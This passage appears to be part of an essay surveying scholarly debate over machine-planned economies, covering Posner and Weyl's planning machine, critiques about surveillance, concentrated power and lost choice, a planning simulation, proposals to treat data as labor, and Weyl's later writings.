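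Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, has doubts about extending this model to planned economies. He also argues that knowledge can move the other way, from headquarters to local businesses. Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, and an independent restaurant owner with a good AI could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that used to take a large company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, and that local decisions may work better for rare cases, unusual tastes and periods of rapid innovation. They expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves. But B's new use for steel is one of these exceptions, and it is the case that matters most to Boettke and Candela.

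### Max and the managers

Parson (2020) asked in *Max* what an ideal planning machine would do. His imaginary AI, Max, has unlimited computing power. People still work, choose what to consume, and run firms.

In the first version, Max sets quantities, sending each firm workers and materials on schedule and giving it a quota of goods to deliver. Parson thinks this version would be badly impaired even with enough computing power and data, because the managers have their own interests and have information that Max lacks. They can cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat their workers, as long as they can hide it. Max could give more detailed orders, but the managers would then lose the discretion that was the reason for using humans. Parson thinks AI managers separate from Max would change the problem but not eliminate it.

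In the second version, Max sets prices and lets firms decide what to buy and make. Managers who are allowed to keep enough of the profit now have a reason to look for cheaper inputs and better methods. This is close to Lange's board, except that Max finds the right prices immediately, which requires the information that trading would have revealed. Parson thinks sensors, company accounts and purchase records probably supply most of it, but he calls it "a contestable assumption" that Max could keep the tacit knowledge problem manageable.

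Parson prefers a third version, in which Max lets the market set prices, then taxes or subsidizes each sale to account for harms and benefits to outsiders. Suppose A's second tonne is used in a process whose smoke does 20 worth of damage to the neighbors. The usual division is then worth 210, not 230. If Max adds a tax of 20 to steel for that process, and the market price settles at 45, A would have to pay 65 for a tonne worth 60 to it, so B takes the tonne instead. The total is then 220, with no smoke. Max still has to estimate the damage, which prices don't reflect, but he doesn't have to find out what steel is worth to A and B. So Parson's version still relies on the market even though Max has unlimited computing power, which makes it very different from the epilogue's example of the car at the door.

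### A planner that beat two markets

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) used a simulation with 150 sectors to compare a planner with two markets, a basic one and one with stronger buffers against shocks. A scoring program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. On five cases held back for testing, the planner's average loss was 0.110, against 0.270 for the buffered market and 0.313 for the basic one. The planner also scored best in each of another 100 simulated economies.

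Fernández Salguero himself says that this doesn't establish that planning is better, because the design favors the planner. The program scatters 140 firms at random over 150 sectors, and in the economy he checked, 61 sectors (40.7%) had no firm. No firm can move into an empty sector, however high the price there, while the planner sets a target for every sector. Only the planner uses the table that shows which goods are used to make which others. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. It also has the planner put essential goods first, which the scoring rewards, and gives the markets no equivalent rule. Running more test cases only repeats these advantages. The test cases were also hardly new, since four of the five came from the same families of economies as the training cases.

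The simulation also assumes away most of the knowledge problem. The planner misjudges demand by about 3.3% on average, but it receives every sector's true capacity and a summary of the local information that is supposed to be hidden from it. Innovation enters only as a penalty in the score, so no firm finds a new use for steel. In a separate test of honesty, 1,500 simulated participants exaggerated their needs by between 15% and 140% and did not benefit from it. But each participant's penalty depended on how far their report was from an audit figure that was already close to the truth, and a planner with such a figure for B's second tonne would have little need to ask B.

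## Who would hold power in an economy planned by machines

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, and a planning machine sent people goods they liked as much as anything they would have chosen, somebody would still have to set the machine's goals, and could change them. The machine would also assign work. In Dagan's summary, Posner and Weyl imagine that its data would come from "a voluntary (or possibly legally mandated) system of continuous surveillance". They see particular dangers in letting it govern careers, political judgments and romances. People could lose years to the wrong career, which is harder to undo than returning a Prius they don't want.

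Dagan thinks people would lose something even if the machine always guessed right. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives anyone who plugs into it whatever experiences they desire. Nozick would refuse to plug in because he wanted to live his life himself. The epilogue's machine differs in that it delivers a real car, but Dagan's concern is who decides. Posner and Weyl think the landowner who holds out for 150 gives the market false information, but Dagan sees being able to hold out as part of being independent, at least when the property is someone's home or the thing for sale is their labor.

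Hitzig and Weyl (2020), in *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, replied that the book used welfare as a simplifying assumption, which they called false but useful, and never as the ultimate value. This is hard to reconcile with the epilogue, which needs welfare as its standard. They added that when one owner loses the power to hold out, everyone who might want the home gains some freedom. They also wrote that the book itself had rejected the speculative proposals Dagan criticized most, because these were too complex. They didn't name those proposals, so it is unclear whether they meant the planning machine.

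### Giving up choices one at a time

Pałka argues that people might give up their economic freedom without deciding to. He imagines a day in a planned life. An algorithm has picked your alarm tune and your clothes, and a drone has delivered the breakfast you feel like eating. A car takes you to the day's job, and in the evening you go on a date with a stranger who suits you perfectly. You rate everything, so if you complain of too much salmon, you get beef the next day. Now and then the planner offers you a choice, but choosing is tiring and the results are worse, so you stop choosing. You can fly to the tropics only once every few years, but the same goes for everyone you know.

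Hayek expected planning to become authoritarian because it would fail and the authorities would have to silence complaints, whereas Pałka's planner becomes authoritarian because it succeeds. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, but together the steps do harm. Pałka compares this to New Haven, Connecticut, which a century ago had the second-highest concentration of eighteenth-century houses in the United States. Owners demolished them one by one, each time for a sensible reason, and three are left. He also thinks people may see the long-term harm and give in anyway, like a dieter tempted by chocolate cake.

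The New Haven comparison works only if choices, like old streets, can disappear for everyone once enough people give them up. This seems plausible. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and needs 300 to stay open. The first 700 people who switch to automatic deliveries can still go back. When one more switches, the shop closes, and the remaining 299 lose a choice they wanted to keep.

The planner could be a government, a company or a network of both. Pałka points out that a constitution limits a government, while a contract limits a company. Dissatisfied citizens can vote, but dissatisfied customers can leave only if there is another planner to go to.

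Pałka thinks the shift will happen only if the law allows it, though the law alone can't prevent it. He describes a legal system that leaves companies largely free to collect and use personal data and permits almost any advertisement that isn't false. Advertising can create wants as well as inform people, so a planner with too many Priuses could persuade everyone to want one and then get high satisfaction ratings for supplying them. Pałka wants companies to explain how they personalize what people see, and lawmakers to decide where information ends and manipulation begins. To slow the shift, he suggests stricter data rules, antitrust action and bans on some kinds of marketing. He considers a fully planned life immoral but accepts that others may disagree. His main demand is that no society adopt one without openly choosing it.

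Pałka's evidence that the process has begun is fairly weak. He cites Amazon's recommendations and the move from owning music and cars to subscribing to them. But someone who accepts a recommended blender can easily buy a different one next time. Pałka also says he isn't sure this future is the most likely one.

### Companies that watch instead of asking

Brennan-Marquez and Susser describe more specifically how planning could arrive. In a market, people supply information by buying and selling. Companies such as Amazon, Uber and Facebook also collect it by recording what people do, often without their noticing. Brennan-Marquez and Susser think surveillance could therefore provide the information that markets now supply, even though people have little incentive to reveal it to a planner. Surveillance would also give power to whoever holds the records. These companies tend to grow because users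 attract more users and because leaving is difficult. Moving from Apple's products to Microsoft's, for example, is hard.

One framework classifies economies by whether they rely on markets and whether they enhance freedom. In this framework, today's "platform capitalism" still uses markets but undermines freedom, and it is expected to change in one of three ways. Stronger privacy and antitrust laws could restore an older market capitalism. If nobody intervenes, the result could be "platform feudalism", in which companies plan people's lives and little remains of markets or freedom. A society could also build "digital socialism", in which planning replaces most buying and selling but leaves people freer than before.

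Brennan-Marquez and Susser warn that an attempt at digital socialism could easily end in platform feudalism. If people won't tell the planner what they need, the planner will be tempted to watch them. They think a democratic planner would have to earn people's trust, so that people would willingly share this information to further goals they had chosen together. This is a lot to ask, since people would have to keep trusting the plan even in years when its results were disappointing.

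Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can become political power. They cite census research on American retailing, in which the share of sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. National chains replaced them long before modern AI, so the figures show only that an industry can become much more centralized without anyone planning it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that laws can limit centralization even where it would be efficient. For example, rules that let people move their data to a rival make it easier for new companies to compete.

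Brennan-Marquez and Susser also point out that markets allow people privacy, a virtue that the usual defenders of markets neglect. A shop that takes cash doesn't need to know whether its customers call their parents. The law professor Ryan Calo says markets can distribute resources "without having to know everything about everyone". The planning machine can't do this, because it depends on detailed data about everyone.

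Privacy matters more when the planner also controls supplies. The economists Milton and Rose Friedman argued that other sellers protect a buyer from coercion by any one seller. If a planner with no rivals knew who was organizing against it, it could punish them by withholding food, without arresting anyone. Today's markets give weaker protection than the Friedmans' argument suggests, since many sellers now keep detailed records of their customers. But those records don't give a seller control over everything else a customer needs.

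### Freedom for people who need the money

One could reply that many people have little market freedom to lose. Posner and Weyl make this point on page 260 in defense of a different idea, in which people would declare a wage, pay tax on it, and stand ready to work for any employer who offered that wage. Critics might call this coercive, but Posner and Weyl answer that the present system is too. Educated people with marketable talents can choose their work, while many others have to accept harsh jobs for low pay, starve, or put up with the indignities of welfare.

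Brennan-Marquez and Susser find a similar argument in Marx, through the philosopher Jon Elster. A worker can leave any one employer but can't do without employers. They also cite the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who argued that trade is far older than capitalism, and that capitalism is distinctive because it makes people depend on markets even for food and shelter. If a machine reliably delivered both, people who now depend on markets for them might well feel freer.

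Dagan accepts that the present system fails to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, but denies that this is morally equivalent to taking away their independence. Pałka similarly argues that a society is unfair if it lets people choose their own lives without giving them the means, but that it still recognizes that the choice is theirs.

I think poverty is a good argument for giving people food, housing or money, but not for giving a machine control over their choices. Someone who loses a job can apply for another, even if the options are bad, but someone cut off by the only planner has nowhere else to apply. Brennan-Marquez and Susser don't recommend a particular system, but they suggest how a mixture might work. A society could take food, shelter, health care and education out of the market, so that nobody had to accept a job to survive. It could keep markets for luxuries, new products,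 books and films (which reveal a lot about the people who choose them), and let people choose their employers in a market too.

### Paying people for their data

Posner and Weyl's own proposal for sharing power with digital companies is to treat data as labor. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, describes the present arrangement, in which users are not paid for the data they contribute and do not pay directly for the services they use. Weyl co-wrote that paper, as did the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had suggested a similar idea in a 2013 book. If companies treated data as labor, the people whose data train a machine would receive wages and could form unions to bargain over them.

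The Prius example shows why people would need unions to bargain over their data. In it, 700 of 1,000 people with similar records, or 70%, picked a Prius. If one of the 700 refuses to share their data, the figure becomes 699 of 999, or 69.97%. The prediction hardly changes, so that person can't demand much for sharing their data again. If all 1,000 refuse together, the machine has no data on people like them, and its owner has a reason to negotiate. The union could ask for money and for limits on what the company records and how it uses that data.

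Posner and Weyl propose treating data as labor in the book's fifth chapter, but they do not seem to have connected this proposal to the planning machine in the epilogue. Neither Dagan's summary of the epilogue nor the passages Brennan-Marquez and Susser quote from it mention paying the people whose data the machine uses.

A union of people who supply data would have less power against a planning machine than against a company in a market. If the union won each member 100 a month, a machine that decides what everyone receives could send them goods worth 100 less. Members could strike by withholding their data, but they would rely on the machine for food during the strike. If the law required them to share their data, they couldn't legally strike at all. Treating data as labor would therefore protect people best while they could still buy what they needed elsewhere. Even then, it might not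 make them equal. The review *when warmed over georgism becomes neoliberalism* quotes Posner and Weyl's admission that "large inequalities" might emerge and require further reforms.

Weyl later criticized the chapter in *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020). He wrote that most data concern several people, so individuals can't meaningfully own them. A record of someone calling their parents is also about the parents, who lose some privacy and get nothing if the child sells it. Weyl thought this was perhaps the strongest case for data unions, and that the chapter had missed it. He also thought the chapter focused too much on money and too little on privacy, misinformation and attention, which a union could bargain over as well.

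### Weyl's later work

Some of Weyl's writing since the book bears on the planning machine, even where he doesn't mention it. In *Central Planning as Overfitting* (2018), Weyl and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested judging how centrally planned a system is by counting its "knobs", the settings that somebody has to choose. A carbon tax has one main knob, the rate, while a regulation with ten thousand clauses has many.

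A system with many adjustable settings can fit the past too closely. Suppose a country used 100, 103 and 99 tonnes of steel in three successive years, and the differences were mostly chance. A planner with one setting, the average, expects about 101 tonnes next year. A planner with three settings can draw a curve that passes exactly through all three figures, but it predicts 88 tonnes, which is a worse forecast. Buterin and Weyl add that many settings make corruption easier, because officials can adjust one to favor a friend and few people will notice. Such systems are also hard for the public to trust. People trust airplanes without understanding them because they can see that planes land safely, but nobody can run a whole economy repeatedly to test the plan.

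Buterin and Weyl were criticizing complicated auctions and regulations, such as the auction that reassigned American broadcast frequencies, but a planning machine would have far more settings than any auction. Their argument about fitting the past too closely is weaker than it looks for the Prius, because a machine could learn from millions of households, and they acknowledge that some complex machine-learning methods resist the problem. The argument is stronger for deciding how many steel plants a country should build, since there are few past cases to learn from. Their points about corruption and trust apply to both decisions.

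Weyl's 2020 essay is mostly about the book's proposals and doesn't discuss the epilogue. He called the book "profoundly economistic" and accused it of a technocratic view of social change. Economists, he argued, tend to see only separate individuals and a central authority that arranges their incentives, and to ignore the families, workplaces and communities in between. The voting proposal, for example, treats a couple as two strangers. He still supported experiments with the proposals, but worried that technologists might impose them from above. The planning machine seems to me the purest example of what he criticizes. If it studied two partners separately, for example, it might send them a Prius each when they wanted to share one.

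In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu, Weyl and colleagues (2021) objected to the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people, because it leaves decisions to a few engineers. They noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in one year, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3, which was developed by a staff of about 150. They said this investment, nearly $7 million per employee, was roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison exaggerates the engineers' power, since Gosplan directed investment for a whole country and OpenAI was making a product that customers could refuse. In the economy the epilogue describes, though, a small technical staff might have power as broad as Gosplan's.

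Siddarth and colleagues also warned that a system built to maximize a measurable target tends to stop serving what people care about. Social media companies, for example, tried to maximize clicks and ended up spreading outrage. A planning machine that maximized satisfaction ratings would carry the same risk.

Weyl later wrote *Plurality* (2024) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and many other contributors. Its chapter *Social Markets* describes markets as a "thin shell" around richer human relationships, which they can support or damage. It warns against letting markets concentrate power in private organizations, but says that nobody who shares the book's aims should wish them away. People with almost nothing in common still need some way to deal with one another, and the chapter argues for global markets over a global government because a government would be more likely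 to make everyone alike. Unlike the epilogue's case for markets, this one would still hold if a computer could plan the whole economy instantly.
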